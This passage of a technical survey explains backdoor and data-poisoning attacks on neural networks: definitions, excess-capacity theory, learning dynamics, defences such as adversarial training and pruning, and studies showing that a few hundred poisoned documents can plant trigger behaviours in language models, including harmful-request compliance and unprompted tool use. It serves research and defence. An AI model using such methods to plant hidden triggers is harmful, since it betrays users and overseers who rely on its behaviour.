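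Tao and colleagues make the best case for leaving intent out of the definition of a backdoor. Under their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor if some fixed change to its inputs makes it give a chosen label to most examples of a class, while a person would still classify them correctly. The weakness counts whether or not anyone planted it, just as a software vulnerability counts whether or not the programmer intended it. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, and scanners designed for planted backdoors caught at most 65 of them. An attacker can exploit either kind, so a user who wants a safe model has reason to look for both.

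But all 56 models had at least one backdoor. If every ordinary model has one, finding a backdoor in a particular model is no evidence that its trainer tampered with it. Requiring secrecy does not help much, because someone could compute a toaster sticker for an honest model and tell nobody.

In *Backdoors*, a work on ordinary software, Thomas and Francillon argue that intent distinguishes a backdoor from an accidental flaw. They compare the system as its developer understands it, as it really is, and as the user expects it to be. A backdoor is present in the first two, while an accidental flaw is present only in the second. This distinction determines who is accountable and affects what the user should do, since better data may cure a shortcut but won't protect the user from a dishonest supplier. Definitions in machine learning often include an attacker too. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor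 Attacks?* (2026), for example, refers to "attacker-defined behavior". Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" for unplanted flaws because "trojan" implies intent.

An attacker can deliberately exploit a flaw that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An enemy could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. Attackers who do plant a backdoor may need to change only the labels in the training data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) does this with ImageNet, using everyday objects that already appear beside other things in the images as triggers.

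The definition of a backdoor should include intent, but only in the sense that someone deliberately built the link between trigger and answer into the model. The motive need not be hostile, since some owners plant backdoors in their own models to prove ownership. If the definition covered only behaviour and secrecy, the toaster sticker would count as a backdoor in a model that nobody had tampered with. Because intent is part of the definition, testing a model's behaviour can reveal a dangerous weakness but can't establish whether it is a backdoor. That requires evidence about how the model was made, such as training records or the original data.

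## Spare capacity and why it makes a backdoor possible

An attacker can link a trigger to a wrong answer in a network of fixed size only if the intended task leaves some capacity spare. A model has this excess capacity if it can fit further arbitrary behaviour while staying correct on the real task. It is over-parameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Ngo and colleagues equate the two when they explain over-parameterisation as the model's "excessive learning ability". They are related, but counting a model's parameters, or its surplus parameters, does not show whether it has room for a backdoor.

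### Counting the weights of the digit network

Gu and colleagues published the layout of their digit network, which gives the number of weights in each layer.

| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 16 filters of 5 × 5 | 400 |
| Second convolutional layer | 32 filters of 5 × 5 × 16 | 12,800 |
| First fully connected layer | 512 inputs × 512 neurons | 262,144 |
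| Second fully connected layer | 512 inputs × 10 digits | 5,120 |
| Total | | 280,464 |

There are also 570 biases. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the network has between four and five weights for every image.

A much smaller model can classify most MNIST digits correctly. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, fitted a linear model that got about 85% of them right, compared with 99.5% for Gu and colleagues' network. The linear model has only 7,840 weights, one for each pair of a pixel and a digit, or about one for every eight training images.

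But Granziol put a backdoor in the linear model too. He stamped a small square in the lower right corner of 10% of the training images, and the resulting change in the model's weights closely matched the square. So having fewer weights than training images doesn't protect a model from backdoors.

For both models, the corner that holds the trigger is also dark in every clean image. In the linear model, the attacker can therefore set that corner's weights freely.

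### A backdoor in two dimensions

The smallest example of this needs only two weights. Suppose every clean input is a point $(x, 0)$, with $x$ between 0.2 and 1 or between −1 and −0.2. The correct label is the sign of $x$. The model outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the input's coordinates. The trigger sets the second coordinate to 1, and the target label is "positive".

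The weights $(1, 2)$ give a backdoored model. A clean point $(x, 0)$ has the score $x + 2 \cdot 0 = x$, which has the right sign. A triggered point $(x, 1)$ has the score $x + 2$, which is at least 1, so the model labels it positive whatever $x$ is.

Testing on clean points can't reveal the backdoor, because every model with a positive first weight gets all of them right. The second weight affects only triggered points. If the first weight is 1, the trigger does nothing when the second weight is between −0.2 and 0.2. When the second weight is 0.5, the trigger works on points with $x$ between −0.5 and −0.2, and when it is above 1, the trigger works on every point with negative $x$.

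A model that takes only $x$ as input can't have this backdoor, because its input is the same with and without the trigger. Adding parameters doesn't change this. If the model multiplied $x$ by a thousand weights in turn, it could still only output the sign of $x$ or its opposite. The model with two weights can still have a backdoor even if the trainer collects a billion clean examples, because none of them constrains the second weight.

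The attacker doesn't need many poisoned examples either. Suppose the attacker adds the point $(-0.9, 1)$ with the label "positive". Any model that classifies this point and the clean ones correctly must have a second weight more than 0.9 times its first. The trigger then works on every negative point from −0.9 to −0.2 and may fail only on those between −1 and −0.9. If the negative points are spread evenly over their range and the attacker poisons 99 of them at random, on average at most 1% of negative points lie beyond the most negative poisoned one. The same 99 examples are enough whether the trainer has a thousand clean examples or a billion.

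Further training on clean data doesn't remove this backdoor. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and on clean data the second weight's input is always zero. The weight therefore stays at 2 unless the training method penalises large weights. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a similar effect in deep networks. The neurons that carry the backdoor are inactive on clean data, so retraining on clean data barely changes them. The paper proposes deleting the neurons that are least active on clean data, then retraining. Real networks don't always use separate neurons for clean data and the backdoor, as Wenger and colleagues found with face recognition.

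### Manoj and Blum's definitions

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, developed a general theory of this kind of spare capacity. They consider tasks with two labels, +1 and −1. The set of all possible inputs is $\mathcal{X}$, and clean inputs follow a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. From a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a certain architecture, the learner picks a classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data (empirical risk minimisation). One classifier in the collection, $h^*$, gives every input its true label.

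A patch function adds the trigger to an input. The change can be easy to see, but it must not affect the true label, so $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$ for clean inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the patch function turns $(x, 0)$ into $(x, 1)$, and the true label is still the sign of $x$.

The attacker knows $\mathcal{D}$ and $h^*$ and chooses a target label $t$, a patch function and a number $m$. They take $m$ random inputs from the other class, patch them, label them $t$ and add them to the clean training data. The attack succeeds if:

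- some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors on the combined training data;
- with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner ends up with a classifier that gives the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of patched inputs from the other class, however many clean examples there are.

Clean accuracy isn't on the list because it follows when the learner has enough clean examples. The success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, as Guo and colleagues also recommend.

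Manoj and Blum then define memorisation capacity. Take $k$ sets of inputs, $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, that have no members in common. The collection $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning them labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ such that

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for every } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

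The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. The second condition means that clean inputs fall in these sets with probability zero, because otherwise a classifier that mislabelled one of the sets would make errors on clean inputs. This is stricter than the usual notion of memorising training data, because the classifier must also be correct on the real task.

In the two-dimensional example, the capacity is exactly 1. It is at least 1 because the weights $(1, 2)$ label all triggered points positive, $(1, -2)$ labels them all negative, and both are correct on clean points. We can fix the first weight at 1, since only the ratio of the weights matters. As the second weight increases, each point off the horizontal axis changes its label exactly once, so two such points go through at most three of the four possible combinations of labels. Memorising two sets would require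 all four, so the capacity is less than 2.

### The bound from VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is a standard measure of how flexible a collection of classifiers is, and it also gives an upper limit on memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of points that the collection can label in every possible way. A straight line can divide three points in the plane in all eight ways, provided they aren't in a row, but no four points can be divided in all sixteen ways, so lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. In $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of $d + 1$, or $d$ if the boundary must pass through the origin.

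Memorisation capacity can't exceed the VC dimension. If a collection can memorise $k$ sets, it can label $k$ points, one from each set, in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $k$.

Memorisation capacity can be anywhere between zero and this limit. In an extreme example from Manoj and Blum, every clean input is the same point, the origin. Linear classifiers through the origin then have a capacity of $d$, equal to their VC dimension, because fitting the clean data uses none of their flexibility. Unlike VC dimension, which depends only on the collection of classifiers, memorisation capacity also depends on where the clean data lie.

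### When an attack can succeed

Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the memorisation capacity is at least 1. Only sets of inputs that an attacker could use count towards this capacity, and each set is produced by applying an allowed patch function to all the clean inputs of one class.

A capacity of at least 1 is sufficient because some classifier then gets every clean example and every poisoned example right. The learner makes as few training errors as possible, so it will choose this classifier or another with no training errors. Standard results in learning theory then imply that the chosen classifier also does well on new inputs of both kinds, provided there are enough examples of each. For the poisoned examples, "enough" means a number of the order of

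$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this formula, so the poisoned share of the training data can be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough. If the capacity is $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Capacity is also necessary for an attack to work. If an attack succeeds, a clean input must have zero probability of being among the patched inputs, because the backdoored classifier gets those wrong and its clean accuracy could not otherwise come arbitrarily close to perfect. The true classifier gives the patched inputs one label and the backdoored classifier gives them the other, so they form a set that the collection can memorise, and the capacity is at least 1.

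The formula can greatly overstate how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. For a linear classifier of 784-pixel images, a 99% success rate with 99% confidence would take about 79,000 poisoned images by this formula, even before any constant factor, which is more than the whole MNIST training set. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough. The attacker knows the maximum length of an input, the number of training examples and the settings of the learning algorithm, but none of the examples themselves. The attacker picks a random direction and places one very long example along it. If the clean data don't vary in that direction, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without the poisoned example.

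This attack uses a stronger trigger to compensate for the lack of poisoned examples. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* points out that the theory of excess capacity doesn't show how to substitute one for the other.

### Linear models with unused directions

Manoj and Blum give a lower bound on memorisation capacity for linear classifiers. Suppose inputs have $d$ coordinates but clean data lie in a flat subspace with only $s$ dimensions. In the two-dimensional example, all the clean points lie on a line, so $d$ is 2 and $s$ is 1. If the true classifier separates the two classes with a gap between them, the memorisation capacity is at least $d - s$.

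The proof constructs the backdoored classifiers directly. There are $d - s$ directions $v_1, \ldots, v_{d-s}$ at right angles to the clean data and to each other. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true classifier, taken to lie within the subspace of the clean data. In slightly simplified form, the backdoored weights are

$$\hat{w} = w^* + c\,(t_1v_1 + \cdots + t_{d-s}v_{d-s}),$$

where $t_i$ is the label that the attacker wants from trigger number $i$, and $c$ is larger than any score that $w^*$ gives to a clean input. The added terms contribute nothing to the score of a clean input, which is at right angles to every $v_i$. Adding $v_i$ to an input changes its score by $c\,t_i$, which is enough to decide the label.

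For the digits, every pixel that is dark in all clean images gives one of these directions. One such pixel is enough for a capacity of 1, provided a linear classifier can do the real task perfectly. The argument also applies to models that are linear in a fixed set of features computed from the input, as long as clean data leave at least one feature unused.

The attacker doesn't have to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if $d$ is at least of the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the distance between the clean data and the true boundary. This works because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any small subspace chosen in advance. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, for example, the part of a random trigger that lies within the subspace is typically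 a tenth as long as the whole trigger. If that part is shorter than $\gamma$, it can't change an input's true label, and the rest of the trigger points in directions that the clean data don't use. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues could use a pattern of random noise as a trigger without knowing the rest of the training data.

### Data that fill the space

The opposite case is a linear task with no spare capacity. Manoj and Blum consider a solid, bounded, convex region where a clean input has a positive probability of falling in any small ball inside it. They exclude points on the true decision boundary and require all inputs, including patched ones, to stay within the region. The memorisation capacity of linear classifiers through the origin is then zero. If such a classifier disagrees with the true one anywhere in the region, it disagrees on a whole wedge. Some clean inputs fall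 in that wedge, and the classifier gets them wrong.

The two-dimensional example shows how common these errors can be. If the second coordinate of clean points varied evenly between −1 and 1 instead of always being zero, and $x$ were spread evenly over its range, the weights $(1, 2)$ would misclassify 35% of clean points, and any user who tested the model would notice.

A backdoor can be possible even when the data fills the whole input space. Manoj and Blum also consider numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with classifiers that can switch label several times over that range. Suppose the true label is negative up to 0.5 and positive above it, which takes one switch, and the learner's classifiers can make three. The attacker's patch function replaces every negative input with 0.3. A classifier can use its two spare switches to turn positive at 0.3 and negative again immediately afterwards.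 A random clean input is exactly 0.3 with probability zero, so the backdoor doesn't affect clean accuracy. In general, if the true classifier needs $s$ switches and the learner's classifiers can make $d$, the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down.

A backdoor needs inputs that ordinary data never or almost never include, and a model flexible enough to treat them differently. More parameters tend to make a model more flexible, but their number alone doesn't determine whether an attacker has room for a backdoor. A single weight on a normally dark pixel is enough, even though a thousand redundant weights on $x$ would provide no room at all.

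Real data usually vary at least slightly in every direction. Photographs, for instance, contain some noise almost everywhere. But an attacker can usually use a direction in which clean data vary very little. In the two-dimensional example, the weights $(1, 2)$ still classify every clean point correctly if the second coordinate varies by less than 0.1 either way. Peinemann and colleagues cite a more general result by Wang and co-workers, who showed that when clean data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the most successful trigger direction is the one in which the data vary least.

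### Limits of the theorems

The result that no attack is possible at zero capacity gives users less protection than it seems to, because it only rules out attacks that can bring clean accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. A trigger that appears in even a tiny share of clean inputs doesn't count towards the capacity, since a classifier that obeys it will get those inputs wrong. But a user's validation data would almost certainly not contain a trigger that rare.

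The theory covers only two labels, so it doesn't directly apply to the ten-digit network or to the three classes of American traffic signs. It also assumes that some classifier in the collection performs the real task perfectly, and that the learner selects a classifier only by minimising training errors. Real training methods favour some classifiers over others even when their training errors are equal, and this affects whether a network learns the trigger. A dishonest trainer who sets the weights directly doesn't depend on the learning method. They only need a backdoored set of weights to exist and a way to find it.

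Manoj and Blum warn that their results on detecting poisoned data don't automatically extend to deep learning, because arguments based on VC dimension don't explain why neural networks do well on new inputs. The proof that a positive capacity makes an attack possible relies on the same kind of argument. If a network could fit any labeling of the 60,000 training images in a two-class task, its VC dimension would be at least 60,000, and the formula would require some six million poisoned examples to guarantee a 99% success rate. Gu and colleagues' attack worked with far fewer. For deep networks, the theory therefore explains where backdoors can fit better than it predicts how many poisoned images an attack needs.

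### Taking the room away

A learner can leave less room for a backdoor by accepting only some of the classifiers that fit the data. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear models when the learner is given $\gamma$, the widest possible gap between the clean data and a boundary. The learner allows only weight vectors of length at most $1/\gamma$ and requires every training example to have a score of at least 1 on the correct side. With weights of that length, a trigger must be at least $2\gamma$ long to change a score from −1 to +1. If the trigger is no longer than $\gamma$ and there are enough poisoned examples, no allowed classifier can meet the requirement on every training example, and this failure shows that something is wrong.

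In the two-dimensional example, $\gamma$ is 0.2, so the weight vector can have a length of at most 5. A clean point at $x = 0.2$ needs a score of at least 1, so the first weight must be at least 5. The second weight must then be zero, and the model can't learn the trigger.

Another approach is adversarial training, in which the learner tries to classify each training example correctly even after the worst change an attacker could make to it. Manoj and Blum measure the robust loss, which is the share of training examples that at least one allowed patch function could make the model get wrong. Minimising this loss creates a conflict when the data are poisoned. The clean point $(-0.5, 0)$ is negative, so a robust model must also label $(-0.5, 1)$ as negative, but a poisoned example labels that point positive. With enough data, a low robust loss means that the model resists the backdoor, and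 a high robust loss lets the learner reject the training set. This guarantee assumes that the learner knows which patch functions the attacker might use and can minimise the robust loss, which may be computationally infeasible.

Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST with a small neural network, partly to see what would happen when their assumptions might not hold. The trigger was a faint X in the top left corner. The learner trained against all changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results when the target label was 0:

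| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 6% | 41% |

Results for the other nine target labels were similar. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks, though it raised clean test error somewhat above the 1% to 2% seen with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network failed to learn most of the poisoned examples, so its ordinary error on the training data rose almost in step with their number, from 2% to 33%.

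The robust loss is less useful for detecting poisoning when few examples are poisoned. With 5% of examples poisoned, it was 13%, compared with 9% on clean data, and Manoj and Blum estimated it from 5,000 images with a margin of error of about 2 points. A user without a clean dataset for comparison wouldn't know that 9% was normal. The experiment's trigger also lay within the range of changes the learner had trained against. The single bright pixel in Gu and colleagues' attack changes a dark pixel by much more than that range's limit of 0.3, so the experiment doesn't show that the defence would stop it.

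Granziol gives a more general reason to expect some drop in accuracy. He models very wide neural networks as kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing an input with each training example. The defence, which is closely related to adversarial training, penalises the model according to how sharply its loss changes when its input changes slightly. He proves that a stronger penalty always makes the model fit the training data less well and reduces its effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent patterns in the training labels that it can fit. The penalty therefore weakens both the backdoor and the model's ability to learn the real task. In his tests of deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty always lowered test accuracy.

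The learner could instead try to filter out the poisoned examples without changing the model's capacity. Manoj and Blum prove that this is nearly equivalent to training a model that resists the backdoor. The straightforward direction is that a learner who can filter out enough of the poisoned examples can then use adversarial training on the rest.

For the other direction, suppose the learner has a method that produces a resistant model from poisoned data. The learner splits the training data at random into two halves, trains a resistant model on each, and uses each model to classify the other half. The learner then deletes every example whose label differs from the model's prediction. A resistant model gives a triggered input its true label, so its predictions differ from most of the poisoned labels but only a few of the clean ones. The proof works when poisoned examples make up at most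 a sixth of the data and the training method can tolerate twice the actual share of poisoned examples.

This equivalence is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that filtering needs assumptions, because Manoj and Blum assume that the learner knows in advance which patch functions the attacker could use.

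## Why training picks up the trigger, and whether larger models are more exposed

Excess capacity guarantees only that some set of weights does the real task and also gives the attacker's label to any image containing the trigger. Other sets of weights may fit the same training data, including some that give the attacker's label to every poisoned training image but are unaffected by the trigger in new images. An attack works only if training produces weights that respond to the trigger in new images too.

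### Storing images or learning a rule

A network could fit the poisoned images by memorizing each one as an exception, such as a particular 3 labeled as a 7, or by learning the rule that any image with the patch is a 7. Either way, the training loss goes to zero, but the attacker needs the network to learn the rule so that the trigger works on new images.

Neural networks can store exceptions. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels. Standard networks still fitted these labels perfectly or nearly perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new images. Nothing linked the images to their labels, so the networks could only have memorized the labels case by case.

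A patch attack requires a network to retain much less information. Random labels for 6,000 images in ten classes take about 20,000 bits to write down. A patch rule takes about 22: nine for a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels, nine or ten for its position on a digit image, and three or four for the target label. These description lengths don't measure how hard the labels or the rule are to learn.

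The attack success rate shows whether a network has learned a rule or stored particular examples, but only if it is measured on images outside the training set. In Gu and colleagues' digit networks, the trigger worked on more than 99% of test images, so the networks had learned a rule. Chen and colleagues' attack on one particular photograph is closer to storage.

A network therefore memorises the trigger in the sense that it retains a link between one pattern and one label that nothing in the real task would suggest. The word is misleading if it implies that the network retains the poisoned images. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity uses the first sense, since it counts all inputs with a given trigger as a single set with a single label.

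The rule a network learns can also be narrower than the attacker intended. *Homeopathic Learning* trained a small network further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white corner patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then gave the label 7 to only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%, and the network still almost never gave the label 7 to digits without the patch.

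They explain this with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. Suppose a digit's shape produces a feature with value 3, the patch produces one with value 1, and every poisoned example has both. The smallest weights that give these examples a score of 1 are 0.3 for the shape and 0.1 for the patch, so the patch alone scores only 0.1. Clean examples have the shape without the patch and should score 0, so adding them forces the shape's weight to 0 and the patch's weight to 1, which makes the model rely on the patch alone.

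The same paper reports a stronger version of this effect in a language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it instructed to answer in German, and put the name Michael in each request. The model never answered in German afterwards. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists requested under other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Clean data can evidently help a model learn a trigger, as well as dilute the poisoned data.

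### Why a fixed patch is easy to learn

Each training image pushes the weights in a direction that depends on its pixels and its label. Handwritten 7s differ in slant, thickness and position, so their pushes partly cancel. A fixed patch pushes the same weights in the same direction every time. At least when the attacker has a single target label, every training image with the patch carries that label, so none of them pushes those weights the other way. A small patch also fits inside a single filter in the network's first layer, so the network can detect it without combining information from different parts of the image.

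This last property helps least. Networks also learn Chen and colleagues' faint noise pattern, which covers the whole image but is still constant and predicts the label perfectly.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly networks learn triggers. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of them, including the patch and the blended trigger, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data. The networks also learned an attack faster when it had a higher success rate or used more poisoned images.

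They used this difference to build a defence. Early in training, whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the algorithm pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. Clean images tend to stay near this level, but the network learns the poisoned ones so fast that many still fall below it. The algorithm then picks out the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to get those wrong while it continues to learn the rest. This cut the attack's success rate to near random guessing with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, which would not have happened if the lowest-loss images had been mostly clean.

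The speed difference holds only on average. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and after about 20 passes many clean images have a low one. Two of the attacks could succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a simple filter that missed a small fraction of the poison would leave enough for them to work. Two attacks that work on a network's internal features also slowed the fall in loss somewhat. Strong triggers are commonly learned fast, but an attacker may be able to slow that learning somewhat to avoid detection.

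### A race between the trigger and real features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) explain this speed by following the training of a two-layer network. In their model, an image is a set of tiles. One tile holds a real feature that indicates the class, such as a wheel for a car, and the others hold random noise. Each of the $K$ real features appears in an equal share of the images. The attacker replaces a noise tile with the trigger in $m$ of the $n$ training images and changes those images' labels.

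Every training step adds a little of each tile to the network's filters. The noise tiles point in random directions and mostly cancel. The real features add up, but each one appears in only about $n/K$ images. The trigger adds up over all $m$ poisoned images. If $v$ is the trigger and $g$ is a filter's response to it, then early in training, leaving out constants,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\|v\|^2 g^2.$$

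The $g^2$ appears because the filters in this model barely react to weak signals, so a response grows faster as it gets larger. It starts at about $\sigma_0\|v\|$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random starting weights. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned the trigger, and the same steps give the time for a real feature $u$:

$$T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{n}{m\,\sigma_0\|v\|^3}, \qquad T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{K}{\sigma_0\|u\|^3}.$$

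The second formula assumes that $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Doubling the number of poisoned images halves the time needed to learn the trigger, while doubling the trigger's length $\|v\|$ cuts it to an eighth. For a square patch of fixed brightness, doubling the side doubles the length. With ten real features and 1% of the data poisoned, the network learns the trigger first if it is more than about 2.2 times as long as a real feature. With 10% poisoned, the network learns the two equally fast when they have the same length.

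Li and Liu then prove that, under their assumptions, the trained network has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. The result depends on the number of real features, the share of training data that is poisoned and the relative length of the trigger. It doesn't depend on network size, but the theorem doesn't show whether size matters, because it assumes that the network is heavily over-parameterised. It also assumes that the trigger is at right angles to every real feature.

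Li and Liu varied the amount of training data in their MNIST tests. The smallest poisoned share that gave a success rate above 95% was 4% of 4,000 training images, 3% of 6,000, and 2% of both 8,000 and 10,000, which is 160 to 200 poisoned images in each case. With 100 poisoned images, the success rate was 0.8% when the training set had 2,000 images and 79% when it had 10,000. More clean data helped the attacker, as in *Homeopathic Learning*, but Li and Liu kept their other settings the same, so the larger sets probably also gave the network more training steps.

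### Backdoors without idle neurons

Ngo and colleagues claim that attackers exploit over-parameterisation, which could mean that the backdoor occupies neurons the real task doesn't use. *Fine-Pruning* tested this by reproducing earlier attacks on networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, then deleting neurons from the last convolutional layer. The researchers started with the neurons least active on clean inputs and continued until clean accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points.

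Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs, where any wrong label counted as a success. The backdoors stopped working well once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, and clean accuracy had hardly changed by then. These networks had many idle neurons, and the backdoors depended on some of them.

The researchers then tested whether a backdoor needs idle neurons. They deleted these neurons, trained the backdoor into the reduced network and restored the deleted neurons as decoys. The attack succeeded as often as before on faces and speech, but its success rate on signs fell from 99% to 90%. In the speech and sign networks, clean and triggered inputs now used the same 3% to 15% of the layer's neurons. When a defender deleted neurons from the face network, accuracy on clean inputs dropped below 23% before the backdoor weakened.

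Neurons can be shared in this way because their outputs vary in strength rather than being only on or off. A trigger can make a neuron fire more strongly than usual, or suppress one that the real task relies on. An attacker therefore doesn't need idle neurons, though they make a backdoor easier to remove. The experiment does not show how small a network can be and still carry a backdoor, because the researchers removed neurons from only one layer and put neurons back whenever the reduced network failed to learn both tasks.

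When a backdoor shares neurons with the model's normal task, further training on clean data tends to damage it, because that training changes the weights of neurons that clean data activate. Deleting idle neurons and then retraining reduced the success rate of the ordinary attacks to 0% on faces, 2% on speech and 29% on signs. For the versions built to survive deletion, the rates fell to 0%, 0% and 37%. Retraining alone was much less reliable against the ordinary attacks, leaving success rates of 44% on speech and 92% on signs.

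### Flexibility is not the same as size

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, varied how freely a model can use its weights. They trained classifiers to minimise

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned data}) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega(w)$ is a penalty for large weights and $\lambda$ sets its strength, a form of regularisation. They raised $\beta$ gradually from 0, which ignores the poisoned data, to 1, which counts it in full. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images falls along the way. A steep fall at low $\beta$ means that the model picks up the backdoor readily.

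Most of the tests used simple classifiers on pairs of classes, such as 7s and 1s, with 1,500 training images and 10% of the data poisoned. Weakly regularised models had steep curves, while strongly regularised ones learned the backdoor slowly. At some settings, a model stayed accurate on clean images while mostly ignoring the trigger. Changing $\lambda$ does not change the number of weights, so parameter count can't explain this difference. A larger or more visible trigger narrowed the range of protective settings, which is consistent with the importance of trigger length in Li and Liu's formula.

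Cinà and colleagues also compared two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which has roughly twice as many parameters. They started from pretrained versions and trained them further on ten classes of photographs. The attack success rates were:

| Poisoned share | Passes through the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
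| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every row. But after ten passes, tripling the poisoned share raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 by 46 points, while switching to ResNet-50 raised it by only 30. With 15% poisoned, the gap between the networks shrank to about 6 points. A smaller network can evidently learn this backdoor if it is trained on more examples of it.

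The comparison doesn't isolate size either. The two networks' layers are built differently, and ResNet-50 was 1.4 to 2.6 points more accurate on clean images. Accuracy matters in this attack because the attacker wants each triggered image to be labelled as the next class, so the network still has to recognise the object. A two-point advantage seems too small to account for a 30-point gap, but the architecture or the pretraining might explain it.

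### Larger language models and a fixed number of documents

Language models vary in size far more than the image networks in these experiments. Larger ones usually train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the data would have to write more documents for a larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models do require more poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

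The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers ran every combination three times and measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

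One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This matches Manoj and Blum's theoretical point that an attack can need a certain number of poisoned examples without needing them to be any particular share of the training data.

Li and Liu's formula suggests a possible reason. The number of training steps needed to learn the trigger grows with $n/m$, and when each step uses a fixed number of examples, the number of steps in one pass through the data grows with $n$. The $n$ cancels, so the number of passes needed depends on $m$ alone. This argument is rough because the formula describes a two-layer image network.

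When model size and clean data grow together, the number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant for either of two reasons. Model size and clean data may each matter little, or the extra clean data may dilute the poison while larger models compensate by learning from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible, but their other experiments show little sign of dilution. Halving or doubling the clean data made little difference for the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, and neither did going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. If clean data hardly dilutes the poison, the constant number can be explained without assuming that larger models learn from fewer examples.

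These experiments could still have missed a moderate effect of model size. They used only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the results would look the same even if a 13-billion-parameter model needed 120 to learn the backdoor and a 600-million-parameter model needed 240.

The figure of 250 also comes from tests of only one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor made the model use a software tool without being asked. No run reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times larger than 250. Clean data helped confine the behaviour to prompts with the trigger. When there was at least as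 much clean data as poisoned data, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger.

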